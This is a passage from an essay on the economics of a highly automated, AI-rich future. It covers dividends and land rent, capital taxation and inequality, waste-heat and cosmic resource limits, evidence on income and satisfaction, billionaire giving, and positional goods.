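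### Ten people and three lakeside sites

Suppose ten people each receive a dividend of $10,000 a year, and all want to live on one of three sites beside a lake. The keenest would spend up to 50% of her dividend on rent, the next 45%, and so on down to 5%. Bidding pushes the rent for each site just above $3,500, the most the fourth-keenest person would pay, and the three keenest get the sites.

Now every dividend rises a thousandfold, to $10 million. If people would still spend the same percentages, the rent rises to $3.5 million and the same three people live by the lake. The other seven are much richer but no closer to the water. (The next section covers what may happen to land prices in the long run.)

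Equal dividends do make the result fairer. If one of the ten owned the AI company and had a hundred times the others' income, he could rent all three sites even if he visited them only twice a year. When everyone has the same income, the sites go to the people who would give up the most for them. This would be just as true if the dividends were $10 a year, so this benefit doesn't depend on abundance.

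The village could also compensate the seven by collecting the three rents and sharing them equally. Each of the ten would then receive about $1,050, roughly a tenth of a dividend. Altman defends his land tax on similar grounds. Landowners did not build the shops and railways that make their sites valuable, so he thinks it fair to share that value with the people who did.

However, bids may not rise in step with income. Suppose everything except the lake gives people satiable satisfaction, r / (r + 1) for r units of spending, as in the first section. Ida values a lakeside home at 50 percentage points of that satisfaction, and Tom values it at 10. With ten units each, Ida would pay up to 9.3 for a site and Tom up to 5.8, so Tom would have to be 44% richer than Ida to outbid her. With 10,000 units each, Ida would pay up to 9,999 and Tom up to 9,991, because neither has much else to spend money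 on, and Tom would have to be only 0.08% richer to outbid her. As everything else becomes more abundant, dividends therefore have to be more nearly equal for the sites to go to the people who want them most.

Equal dividends would also turn an auction for the sacred hill into something like a vote. If six members of one faith bid against three equally devout members of another, the six have twice as much money, however large the dividend is.

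### When capital no longer needs workers

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that without heavy redistribution, incomes after automation would become far more unequal. In the past, machines needed workers to run them. As the rich built more machines, each new one added less than the last, while workers became more valuable and their wages rose. Once robots can do the work, owners can keep adding machines without needing more workers, and almost all income goes to the owners.

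Few people own much of what would become valuable. The richest 1% of Americans hold 54% of the public stock that households own, and the poorer half hold 1%. Much of the poorer half's wealth is in their homes. Trammell and Patel expect the very rich to bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach, but they see little reason for a cheap house in Kansas City to gain value from automation.

Families that save more would then pull further ahead. If capital earns 10% a year, and one of two equally rich families reinvests all of its income while the other reinvests half, the first will be about ten times as rich as the second after fifty years. Today the second family's children could partly catch up by earning good wages, but in a fully automated economy they could not.

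The essay's remedy is a high tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. Countries would have to coordinate it, because otherwise investors could move to wherever taxes were low. If investors put all their new money into the lower-tax of two countries, they would hold twice as much there as in the other after around a decade at a 5% return, or after at most a year at a 100% return. Land cannot move, but natural resources make up only about 5% of world income by the essay's estimate, so a tax on them could not limit inequality by itself. Altman's partial answer is to tax companies according to their American revenue, wherever they are based.

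Such a tax could conflict with open global investment. Foreign investors could accept a high tax that was already law when they bought their shares. But if voters raised the tax later, after seeing how rich the owners had become, they might be doing what the host government in Bostrom's proposal had promised to prevent.

Some critics doubt that the inequality would matter. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the analyst Ben Thompson asks why people should care who owns the robots if the robots meet "every material desire". He thinks the remaining complaint is that someone else has more. He also expects ideas about property to change and people to keep paying for human work (covered in a later section).

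In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Scott Alexander relies on charity to provide for everyone else if a few people end up owning everything. Amodei has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, so Alexander jokes that the worst anyone else could end up with is a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

Charity depends on abundance far more than a tax does. If someone with $100 billion divided 10% of it among eight billion people, each would get $1.25. A donor a thousand times richer could give each person $1,250, which is still much less than Altman's fund would pay an American even without any growth. Trammell and Patel expect redistribution by law to become easier if democracy lasts, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved.

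### Who can stop the payments?

A large dividend could settle many disputes over living standards. A lorry driver whose dividend is larger than his old wage has less reason to blockade the robot lorries. But a dividend gives the campaigners against the bull festival no reason to accept it. If the dividend were the villagers' only income, a government that sided with the campaigners could threaten to withhold the money until the festival stopped.

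Some schemes offer people a say as well as money. The law professors behind Sanders's bill write for the LPE Project that taking the tax in stock would give the public "a voice inside the nation's largest AI firms". But shares do not always carry equal votes. In Bostrom's illustration, all shares earn the same profit, though some carry one vote and others 1,000, so the owner of a single 1,000-vote share could outvote 999 people who each own a one-vote share.

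Even a public fund that held most of a company's votes would have to decide how to cast them. Citizens can each spend their dividends as they like, but if they vote on whether the company's AI may help create new kinds of conscious minds, one side has to lose.

People who receive the dividend would be vulnerable mainly because nobody would need their work. Workers can strike, and governments that depend on taxpayers and soldiers have a practical reason to keep them reasonably content. After full automation, a government could stop paying the dividend without losing anything it relied on.

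Trammell and Patel reply that power can also come from the ability to destroy things, and that AI may give more people this ability. They think that, with some imagination, a society could leave ordinary people enough of this power to demand a say in its laws. A reader objected in the comments that engineered diseases threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines, and that a government afraid of its population would have a reason to make it smaller. That seems a serious problem for a plan meant to protect the population.

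Owning shares may be safer than receiving a payment from the state, because taking property away usually requires a court or a new law. Trammell and Patel favour spreading the ownership of capital partly to keep power widely distributed. But share ownership and Altman's constitutional amendment would both protect people only as long as someone enforces them. It would be wise to secure both while employers and governments still need people.

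If the economy grew a thousandfold and the population stayed the same, paying everyone today's average income would take only 0.1% of output. Even rulers who were barely generous might spare that much. The recipients could live comfortably, but they would have no way to make the rulers keep paying.

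## Energy, space and land: the physical limits

An economy a thousand times larger than today's could support everyone on a small fraction of its output. Drexler also uses the thousandfold figure in his case for sharing. Whether such an economy would fit on Earth depends mostly on how much energy it used, because almost all the energy people use ends up as heat.

### How hot would it get?

The world's energy supply reached 600 exajoules in 2025, according to Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy*. That is an average of about 19 terawatts (trillion watts). The physicist Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth* (2022), assumes growth of 2.3% a year, which roughly fits the past century and multiplies energy use by ten every hundred years. At that rate, the world would use about 20,000 terawatts after 300 years.

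Earth absorbs about 123,000 terawatts of sunlight, so this would add about a sixth to the heat it has to get rid of. A planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, measured from absolute zero. Its temperature would therefore have to rise by a factor of

(1 + 20,000 / 123,000)^(1/4) ≈ 1.038.

Murphy's formula applies this factor to 255 kelvin, the temperature Earth would have without greenhouse gases, and gives a warming of about 10 degrees. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) applies it to the actual surface temperature, which gives about 11. Neither figure includes feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour in warmer air.

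| Energy use | Share of absorbed sunlight | Warming before feedbacks | Years at 2.3% growth | Years at 1.4% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 0.2% | 0.1 °C | 100 | 165 |
| 100 times | 1.6% | 1 °C | 200 | 330 |
| 1,000 times | 16% | 10 °C | 300 | 500 |

The last column is there because growth in energy demand has slowed. The International Energy Agency, in *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* (2026), puts growth at 1.3% in 2025 and 1.4% a year over the previous decade. The Energy Institute's *Global electrification reaches tipping point as energy demand hits record highs* (2026) gives 1.7% for 2025. But advanced AI could make growth much faster. If the economy doubled every year, as Hanson thinks possible, and energy use kept pace, the thousandfold rise would take ten years.

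Ten degrees probably understates the danger. In a runaway greenhouse, warming evaporates water, the vapour traps more heat, and the planet becomes too hot for life. Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, report that in climate models this begins with between 10% and more than 21% extra sunlight. The heat from a thousandfold rise in energy use would fall within that range.

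Waste heat is a minor problem today. It adds about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added. Solar power adds less heat than fuel does, because the ground would have absorbed much of the sunlight anyway. It still adds some, because panels are darker than most of what they cover. Supplying 20,000 terawatts with panels that convert a fifth of the light into electricity would take more than half of the sunlight that reaches Earth, leaving little room for farms or forests.

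Engineers could delay the problem by cutting the heat from each unit of energy, but 2.3% annual growth in energy use would cancel even a nine-tenths cut in a century.

### Growing without more energy

Abbot and Malani reply to Murphy that the economy can grow faster than its energy use. Between 1965 and 2020, population grew by 1.54% a year and income per person by 1.73%, while the output from each unit of energy rose by 1.2%. Energy use therefore grew by 2.07% a year, the sum of the first two rates minus the third. If the population stopped growing and the other trends continued, energy use would grow by only 0.53% a year, and Earth would remain habitable for another 1,500 to 2,000 years. If income per person also grew by 1.2% a year instead of 1.73%, energy use would not grow.

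At that rate, people would be a thousand times richer in about 580 years. But efficiency has limits too. Murphy points out that electric motors are already 80–90% efficient and white LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum. Most of the later growth would have to come from goods that need little energy, such as better software or medical advice.

He doubts that this could continue for long. Suppose half the economy depends on physical resources when their supply stops growing. If total output keeps growing tenfold every century, the physical half shrinks to 5% of the economy after a hundred years and 0.5% after two hundred. Food and energy would then cost so little relative to income that one person could buy the whole supply and raise the price. This is a good reason to expect the owners of scarce resources to keep a sizeable share of income, but it gives less reason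 to expect medicine or music to stop improving, since people can value those more without eating any less.

Abbot and Malani also model how innovation affects when the heat limit arrives. Their results depend heavily on how much harder each new discovery is than the last. With a setting that matches past growth, the limit arrives in about 300 years. If discoveries become harder much faster, it arrives in less than 100, because growth then has to come from using more energy. If they become harder slightly more slowly than in the past, it never arrives. This sensitivity means the model cannot predict a date, and it casts doubt on any claim to know one.

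*Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run* (Curtis and Lugauer, 2025) models an economy damaged by the heat it produces. In the model, output per person eventually grows only as fast as people reduce the heat released per unit of output. If that reduction continues at 0.4% a year, about its recent pace, output per person in 2500 would be 98% lower than without the damage. People would still be roughly 180 times richer than today, because without the damage they would have been about 8,000 times richer. But economists designed this kind of damage formula for a few degrees of warming, and it may badly understate the harm from ten or twenty.

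The other reply is to move factories and computers into orbit, where they would release their heat into space. People could all stay on Earth. The Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much power as the world uses, so a thousandfold rise in use would need only one part in 20 billion of the Sun's output.

### How much is out there?

If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, it would match the Sun's entire output in about 1,300 years. People would then have to reach other stars for growth to continue. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) calculates the limit on how far they could go. Because the expansion of space is speeding up, light that leaves Earth today will never reach a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light years away. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance, more than two for each person alive today, and they contain between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars.

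| Source of power | Watts |
|---|---|
| World energy use today | 2 × 10¹³ |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| The Sun | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| The Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ |
| All galaxies within reach | 4 × 10⁴⁶ |

These are upper limits. Ships limited to a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter as ships travelling at nearly light speed. Aliens might already own some of that matter. Ord also warns that the limits would need recalculating if the expansion of space turned out not to be accelerating.

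*Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book on advanced AI, summarises his estimate that such resources could perform at least 10⁸⁵ computational operations, enough to run 10⁵⁸ simulated human lives. Split equally among today's eight billion people, that would be about 10⁴⁸ simulated lives each.

There is little reason to hurry to settle other galaxies. Each year of delay puts about three of them permanently out of reach, but that is only one part in five billion of the galaxies now within reach. Waiting a million years would lose 0.02%. Two groups that want to divide the universe can therefore negotiate for a very long time and lose little, provided neither sends out ships during the talks.

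### Why growth in space slows down

A civilization that spreads in every direction at a constant speed v occupies a sphere of radius vt after t years. If matter is evenly spread, its resources are proportional to the volume of that sphere:

R = k(vt)³.

The yearly growth rate is the yearly increase in R divided by R, which equals 3/t. The speed cancels out, so faster ships bring more resources without raising the growth rate at any given date. After 100 years resources grow by 3% a year, after 1,000 years by 0.3%, and after a million years by 0.0003%.

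Populations can grow much faster than that. Between the years 1,000 and 2,000, the civilization's resources would increase eightfold. A population growing by 1% a year would increase about 21,000-fold in that time, leaving each person with less than a two-thousandth of their earlier share. Minds that can copy themselves in a day would multiply that much in about two weeks.

Cubic growth is too generous an estimate over long periods. The Milky Way's disc is only about a thousand light years thick, so explorers would soon run out of stars above and below them. Much later, the expansion of space would slow their progress from galaxy to galaxy. Ord calculates that explorers travelling at a constant fraction of light speed would reach half of the galaxies open to them within 30 billion years and 99% within 100 billion.

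The formula limits how much matter people can reach, but they could make better use of what they have. A better-designed computer might run a hundred minds on the energy one mind needs today, although physical laws limit efficiency too.

### Waiting for the cold

A civilization could get more computation from the same energy by waiting to use it. Erasing one bit of information requires a minimum amount of energy, which is proportional to the temperature of the surroundings. Empty space is now at 2.7 kelvin and is cooling as it expands. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculate that a civilization that stored its energy for 1.4 trillion years could perform up to 10³⁰ times as much computation with it. On that figure, the mass of the Earth, converted to energy, would support more computation in the cold future than the observable universe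 could today.

If this is right, a patient group would need much less territory, because a single cluster of galaxies used late would be worth far more than everything within reach used early. But the group would have to guard a huge unused store from less patient neighbours for a trillion years. Sandberg and colleagues assume that civilizations can keep order among their members and defend their space.

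Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the argument that a civilization should wait for space to cool before computing. A computer can transfer its disorder to matter that is not yet in equilibrium, such as two bodies at different temperatures, instead of to empty space. Erasing one bit this way uses up one bit of order, whatever the date. Waiting would help only after a civilization had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used it up. They add that the cooling of space gives a civilization another reason to seize as much matter as possible, including matter that looks useless.

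This objection seems sound for the universe as it is now, full of hot stars and cold dust. It also removes the most hopeful part of the case for patience, because a neighbour that can be content with one cluster under the first theory should want all of them under the second.

Whichever theory is right, civilisations in different groups of galaxies would eventually be unable to attack or rob one another. Ord estimates that in about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will have carried neighbouring groups so far apart that nothing can travel between them. He notes that this might give the civilisations in each group more liberty in how they run their affairs. Until then, those that disagreed would still have to avoid destroying one another.

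### House prices since 1870

People who want to stay on Earth face a much nearer limit. The planet has a little under two hectares of land per person, including deserts and ice. Giving everyone a thousand times as much would require the population to fall to about eight million.

Knoll, Schularick and Steger (2017), in *No Price Like Home*, collected house prices for 14 advanced economies from 1870 to 2012. They found that inflation-adjusted prices hardly changed until the mid-twentieth century and then rose strongly, though by very different amounts in different countries. The price of a house covers both the building and the land under it. Long records of land prices are rare, so they compared house prices with construction costs to estimate how much of the change came from land. They attribute about 80% of the rise since the Second World War to land.

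Countries were also growing richer before 1950, so growth alone does not explain why land prices rose so sharply after that. The study offers transport as one explanation. Railways, and later cars, let people live further from their work, which in effect added land to every city. Once roads reached most places, there was less land left to add this way. Faster transport could have the same effect again, at least for people who care more about travel time than about the view.

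Part of what the method counts as land is really permission to build. Glaeser, Gyourko and Saks (2005) separated the two in *Why Is Manhattan So Expensive?* A developer can add a floor to a tower without buying more land. If flats sell for much more than an extra floor costs to build, something other than a shortage of land must be stopping developers from adding floors. The economists concluded that building restrictions accounted for half or more of the value of Manhattan flats.

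That result is about the level of prices in one unusually tall place, rather than the rise in all 14 countries. But it shows that a city can be short of homes while it still has room for them. Changing the rules would help at any level of wealth. However, the rules often exist because neighbours want sunlight, quiet or a familiar street, so allowing a new tower settles the dispute over housing by overriding what those neighbours want.

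### When machines are plentiful and land is not

A fixed factor is an input that nobody can produce more of, such as land. Its importance in an automated economy depends on how easily machines can replace it. Suppose machines do all the work, their owners receive 95% of income, and landowners receive the other 5%, which is Trammell and Patel's estimate of the share that goes to natural resources today. The number of machines then rises a hundredfold while land and technology stay the same. The table uses a standard production function and three values for the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another.

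| Elasticity of substitution | Total output | Landowners' share | Total rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (easy) | 91 times | 0.5% | 10 times |
| 1 (middling) | 79 times | 5% | 79 times |
| 0.5 (hard) | 17 times | 84% | 283 times |

When machines replace land easily, landowners become richer, but their share of the economy's income shrinks. In the last row, landowners end up with most of that income, and machine owners earn less than three times what they did before, despite having a hundred times as many machines. Output in that row can never rise more than twentyfold, however many machines people build, unless each hectare also becomes more productive.

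Farms and factories have been finding such ways. In Abbot and Malani's data, land in use grew by only 0.07% a year from 1960 to 2016, while world output per unit of land grew by 3.85% a year, an eightfold rise overall. These figures are much closer to the first two rows than to the third. They are less reassuring about land that people want for its own sake, because a machine cannot replace a house by the lake for someone who wants to live there.

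The same choice of elasticity affects wages. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model an economy in which AI takes over more and more tasks, and find that shortages of factors of production that nobody can reproduce may make wages fall further. The choice of elasticity also affects plans for sharing AI wealth. If land proved hard to replace, the tax on natural resources that Trammell and Patel thought too small to limit inequality could become the most important tax for that purpose, and Altman's levy on land would raise far more than his levy on companies.

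Energy could become the fixed factor instead if people reached the heat limit on Earth before they could move industry into space. Whoever held the right to release heat would then be in the position of the landowners in the table. Governments would have to divide that right among countries, much as they now argue over carbon emissions, and more growth would only make each share more valuable.

### Wants that meet a limit

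Land is already scarce for people who want a home in the middle of a major city or on a particular beach. Taller buildings and faster trains can help those who want to live in the city, but economic growth mostly raises the price of a home on the beach.

Everyone may be able to live in ordinary comfort without ever reaching a physical limit, but only while the population stays near ten billion. If ten billion people each used 10 kilowatts, slightly more than the average American does now, the total would be 100 terawatts, and the waste heat would warm the planet by about a twentieth of a degree.

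More extravagant wants would run into the heat limit within a few centuries, or within decades if AI makes the economy grow much faster. Drexler imagined billionaires building starships. A thousand-tonne ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light has about three-quarters as much energy as the world used in 2025. Power generated on Earth could supply a few such launches a year, but a fleet would need power stations in space.

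Someone who wants as many happy minds as possible would come into conflict with people who have other goals long before space runs out. Settling the last galaxy would take billions of years, but every galaxy given to another purpose, even the first, leaves room for fewer happy minds.

No share of energy would be large enough for a person who wants to live forever. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, conclude that no civilization can last forever if the expansion of space keeps accelerating. A trillion years may satisfy most people who say they want to live forever, but those who mean it literally would still compete for energy to live a little longer.

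## Do people's wants run out as they grow rich?

Most people would settle for much less than eternal life. If their wants are limited, a small share of a very rich future could satisfy them almost fully, as Shulman and Bostrom assume in their compromise with digital minds. Drexler's case for sharing would then also hold after growth ends.

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1930) expected rich countries to be close to that point by 2030. He predicted that their living standards would rise between fourfold and eightfold in a hundred years, provided there were no major wars and no large rise in population.

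Keynes divided needs into absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative needs, which they feel only because they want to be above others. He thought people might satisfy their absolute needs sooner than anyone expected, and that a fifteen-hour week would then be enough work for most of them. Relative needs may never end (the next section covers them).

Keynes forecast the growth of incomes roughly correctly, but he was wrong about working hours. By 2001, British output per person was about 3.7 times its 1930 level, despite a world war. But full-time employees still worked about 37 hours a week, down from about 48 in Keynes's day. On those figures, ten hours of work a week would have paid for the average living standard of 1930.

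Hardly anyone made that choice. Some people couldn't, because employers rarely offer a ten-hour week, and many took part of the gain as longer education, holidays and retirement. But most also wanted things that were luxuries in 1930 or didn't yet exist, such as central heating and flights to Spain. AI may bring the fifteen-hour week by taking over people's jobs, but that wouldn't show their wants had run out.

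### Food and everything else

Wants for particular goods do run out, or nearly run out. In 1857 the statistician Ernst Engel found that poorer families spent a larger share of their money on food, a pattern now called Engel's law. The share also falls as countries grow richer. American families spent about two-fifths of their money on food in 1901 and about an eighth a century later.

Suppose a household spends $4,000 of its $10,000 income on food, and its food spending rises with the square root of its income. If its income rises to $100,000, it will spend about $12,600 on food, or 13% of its income. Its spending on everything else can rise from $6,000 to $87,400, nearly fifteen times as much.

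Engel's law therefore supports a plan to give everyone enough to eat, since even very rich people can eat only so much. It doesn't show that wants as a whole are limited, because people can spend the money they don't need for food on other things, including ones nobody has invented yet. Rich households do save a larger share of their income. They may have run out of things to buy, but they may also want to leave money to their children or enjoy the power that comes with wealth.

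### Income and life satisfaction

Researchers can also ask people how satisfied they are. Several economists had claimed that extra income stops mattering between $8,000 and $25,000 a year. In *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, Stevenson and Wolfers (2013) tested this claim with Gallup polls from 155 countries, where output per person ranged from about $250 to $64,000. Respondents rated their lives from 0 (the worst possible life for them) to 10 (the best).

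Stevenson and Wolfers found that average satisfaction rose roughly with the logarithm of income, by about 0.23 standard deviations for each doubling. One standard deviation here is the typical spread of answers within a country. The link was stronger among countries with incomes above $15,000 per person than among those below. Smaller surveys gave less certain results, and in three of ten comparisons from the World Values Survey, the two could not rule out that income made no difference among rich countries.

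They found no satiation point within countries either. In 61 of 98 countries, the link between income and life satisfaction was stronger among households with more than $15,000 a year than among poorer ones. In one American poll, everyone with an income above $500,000 was "very satisfied" with life, but the poll included only eight such people.

A logarithmic relation has no ceiling. Each extra dollar adds less than the one before, but every doubling of income still adds the same amount of satisfaction. On a graph with income in dollars on the horizontal axis, the curve looks almost flat at high incomes, which may be why so many people have seen a limit there.

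### Does mood stop improving?

People may judge their lives to be better without feeling better from day to day. In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' daily mood stopped improving once income reached about $75,000 a year. In *Experienced well-being rises with income*, Killingsworth (2021) found no such limit in more than a million reports of how people felt at that moment.

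The two sides then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together in *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023), using reports from 33,391 employed Americans, who typically answered questions on their phones three times a day. Among the least happy 15 to 20%, mood rose with household income up to about $100,000 and hardly at all after that. Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that money may do little to relieve the troubles these people still have, such as bereavement or depression. Among people in the middle, mood kept rising at about the same rate, and among the happiest 30% it rose faster above $100,000 than below.

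Even the flattening among unhappy people is uncertain. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, objects that the researchers took the $100,000 threshold from the 2010 study instead of estimating it. Their method also allowed happiness to jump at the threshold. When Arslan let the data determine the shape of the curve, a straight line did about as well as a bent one. If the curve flattened at all, it did so above $200,000, where there were few respondents.

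The effect of income on mood is small in any case. Between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000, the typical person's mood differed by about five points out of 100. Killingsworth and colleagues note that in the 2010 study, having four times the income affected mood about as much as the weekend did, and less than a third as much as a headache.

### How much more do millionaires want?

Keynes called the wealthy people of his time "our advance guard" because they had already reached the age of leisure, and he thought most of them were using their leisure badly. *The Amount and Source of Millionaires' Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness* (Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) draws on two surveys of today's wealthy, covering more than 4,000 millionaires in 17 countries. In one survey, the average satisfaction of wealth groups ranged only from 5.79 to 5.97 out of 7. In the other,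 people with more than $10 million were slightly happier than people with $1 million to $2 million, but people with $2 million to $10 million were not.

Many of the millionaires still wanted more. Those who weren't already close to extremely happy, and who thought more money would make a difference, said how much wealth they would need to get there. The most common answer, from 27%, was ten times as much as they had. The answers were similar whether people had $1 million or more than $10 million. If wants ran out at some fixed sum, the richer respondents should have named smaller multiples.

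But 37% of those asked said no increase in wealth would raise their happiness by even one point out of ten. Donnelly and colleagues point out that these people might have had enough already, or might have thought that no realistic sum would help.

In a later study, Killingsworth compared ordinary Americans with millionaires and members of the Forbes list of the richest Americans. Knowledge at Wharton reports that people with low incomes averaged just above 4 out of 7 for life satisfaction, while the wealthy groups averaged close to 6. But evidence about the very richest is limited. The only earlier sample of millionaires that Donnelly and colleagues describe had 49 people from the 1983 Forbes list, each worth over $125 million.

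These surveys cannot show that money made anyone happier, because happy people are more likely to get promoted. Lottery winners provide a better test, though their prizes are usually much smaller than these fortunes. Donnelly and colleagues cite a study of 137 winners, whose prizes averaged about $200,000 and whose well-being was slightly better two years later.

### Would very rich people turn to altruism?

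Perhaps people's wants for themselves run out while their concern for others does not. Keynes thought people would still have good reason to build up wealth for others once they no longer needed it themselves. Forethought expects very rich people to spend most of their resources on whichever want is slowest to be satisfied. If that want is to help others, even people who care only slightly about others would give away nearly all their extra money.

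For example, a woman who spends x dollars a year on herself and gives away y might have a utility of ln x + y / 10,000,000. She would spend the first $10 million of her annual income on herself and give away the rest.

This holds only if giving has constant returns, meaning that each dollar she gives is worth as much to her as the last. If her utility is ln x + 0.06 ln y instead, she gives away about 6% of her income, however rich she becomes. Even if giving has constant returns, she may have another want that does too, such as collecting paintings. If she values each dollar spent on paintings slightly more than a dollar given away, she will spend all her extra money on paintings and give nothing.

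| Yearly income | Share given away: constant returns to giving | Logarithmic returns to giving | Constant returns, with a slightly stronger wish to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| $20 million | 50% | 6% | 0% |
| $1 billion | 99% | 6% | 0% |

Forethought raises the same objection with its example of people who collect galaxies, and adds that people may spend their fortunes on an ideology they have never questioned. New technology could also give them more ways to spend money on themselves. Forethought still expects people to spend a larger share altruistically as they grow richer, but it doesn't think the argument gives strong reason to expect most resources to go to altruistic ends.

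### What billionaires give

Today's billionaires provide a rough test. Forethought estimates that they would earn $800 billion a year from a 5% return on their $16 trillion, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income.

Estimates of billionaires' wealth have since diverged. Forbes put it at $20.1 trillion in 2026 (City AM, *Forbes 40th Annual World’s Billionaires List*), while the research firm Altrata put it at $15.1 trillion (Gioino, 2026, *There are fewer than 4,000 billionaires worldwide*).

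Estimates for particular countries are higher. Forbes tracks lifetime giving by the 400 richest Americans, and The Business Standard's *America’s most generous givers* tracks it for the country's 25 leading philanthropists. Altrata also quotes a Charities Aid Foundation estimate for the richest 0.01% of people in Britain. The table applies Forethought's 5% return to each group.

| Group | Wealth | Given in a year | Share of a 5% return |
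|---|---|---|---|
| World's billionaires (Forethought) | $16 trillion | $50 billion | 6% |
| The same giving, with Forbes's 2026 wealth | $20.1 trillion | $50 billion | 5% |
| The same giving, with Altrata's wealth | $15.1 trillion | $50 billion | 7% |
| 400 richest Americans | $6.6 trillion | $32 billion | 10% |
| Britain's richest 0.01% | £548 billion | £8 billion | 29% |
| 25 leading American philanthropists | about $2 trillion | $34 billion | about a third |

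Forethought's figure therefore still looks about right for the world, though it may be too low for some countries. The British figure is probably too high, because it counts only investable assets, which usually leave out homes and private companies. The last row covers people chosen for their generosity.

A 5% return is also far below what many billionaires have recently earned. The 400 richest Americans grew $1.2 trillion richer in one year and gave away $32 billion in the same year, less than 3% of the gain. Their lifetime giving as a share of their wealth fell from 5% to 4.6%.

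People vary widely around the averages. MacKenzie Scott has given away 46% of her net worth, according to Fortune (2026). But only 19 of the 400 richest Americans appear in the Independent Tribune's *TOP 50 DONORS*, a list of the people who gave most in 2025.

Gioino also reports a forecast by Altrata that billionaires' families will inherit $6.6 trillion from them within ten years. That is $660 billion a year, about thirteen times what Forethought estimates they give to charity. This is evidence against the idea that they are waiting until they die to give their money away.

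These results resemble the logarithmic column in the earlier table more than the constant-returns column. But billionaires may be a poor guide to how everyone else would behave with that much money. Most of them built their own fortunes, so they may have wanted wealth more than most people do. Someone who received a billion dollars as a dividend might give away more of it or stop trying to get richer.

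### Would the pattern hold for a millionfold rise?

The country surveys cover roughly a 250-fold range of incomes. Adding the 49 people from the 1983 Forbes list extends the range to at least 25,000-fold, assuming their fortunes earned 5% a year. Forethought expects that the people who decide how society develops after advanced AI will be millions or even billions of times richer than people today.

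The pattern in the country surveys cannot hold through a millionfold rise in income. On Stevenson and Wolfers's estimate, such a rise would increase satisfaction by about two and a half times the gap between the poorest and richest countries. The happiest countries already average more than 7 on the ladder, so people would pass 10, the top, long before then. Either satisfaction would level off, or people would raise their idea of the best possible life, as they might if they learned that others were living for 2,000 years.

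The results for mood are easier to extend to higher incomes. If the typical person's mood kept rising at the same rate, a millionfold increase in income would add about 25 points out of 100. That could fit on the scale, but the projection assumes the trend holds far beyond any income in the data.

Today's rich also cannot buy some of the things that might matter most to people in such a future, such as an extra thousand years of life. If millionaires seem nearly satisfied, that may be because little on sale today could improve their lives much further, and new technology could change that.

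Drexler's argument about the transition to a much richer world needs only logarithmic wants, so it fits the evidence fairly well. Shulman and Bostrom's compromise needs wants that level off faster. In the earlier example with ten billion units of resources, humans with logarithmic wants would need a tenth of the total to be 90% as well off as if they had everything. That is a thousand times the 0.01% the compromise would give them.

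## Status and other goods that cannot be multiplied

Keynes thought the need to feel superior to others might be insatiable. One reason to agree is that the ranks in a group have a fixed total. If ten people are ranked from first to tenth by wealth, their ranks add up to 55, and they still do if all ten become a thousand times richer. Anyone who moves up a place pushes someone else down.

Fred Hirsch's definition of the positional economy in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) includes more than rank. Donald Hirsch quotes it in *Some reflections on the positional economy 25 years on*. It covers anything scarce "in some absolute or socially imposed sense" and anything that crowding spoils. A beach stays quiet only while few people can afford to go there. A degree helps an applicant stand out until every applicant has one, and then employers ask for a second.

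Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, agrees that some goods have a limited supply but finds Hirsch too pessimistic about it. Growth will never give everyone a holiday home in the Hamptons or a child at Harvard, but how much that matters depends on why people want these things. Families that want sea air and good teaching can find both elsewhere, and a richer society can provide more of them. But if a family wants an address because its friends can't get it, it will want a different one once they move in.

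### A race between two job candidates

Contests of this kind can waste money even when nobody is vain. In *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class*, the economist Robert Frank (2004) gives the example of a suit for a job interview. The suit looks good only by comparison with what the other candidates wear, so one candidate's expensive suit makes everyone else's look worse.

Suppose Ana and Ben apply for the same job, which is worth $10,000 more to each of them than their next best offer. A plain suit costs $200 and a tailored one costs $2,000. If they dress alike, each has an even chance. If only one wears a tailored suit, that person's chance rises to 80%. The table shows what each can expect to gain after paying for the suit.

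| | Ben buys a plain suit | Ben buys a tailored suit |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana buys a plain suit** | Ana $4,800, Ben $4,800 | Ana $1,800, Ben $6,000 |
| **Ana buys a tailored suit** | Ana $6,000, Ben $1,800 | Ana $3,000, Ben $3,000 |

Ana gains $1,200 by choosing the tailored suit whatever Ben does, and the same is true for Ben. So both buy one, and each ends up $1,800 worse off than if both had worn plain suits.

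Growth doesn't end this race. If the job and the suits each became worth ten times as much, every number in the table would be ten times larger, and both candidates would still buy tailored suits. If tailored suits became almost free, both candidates would wear them and look for some other advantage, such as an interview coach.

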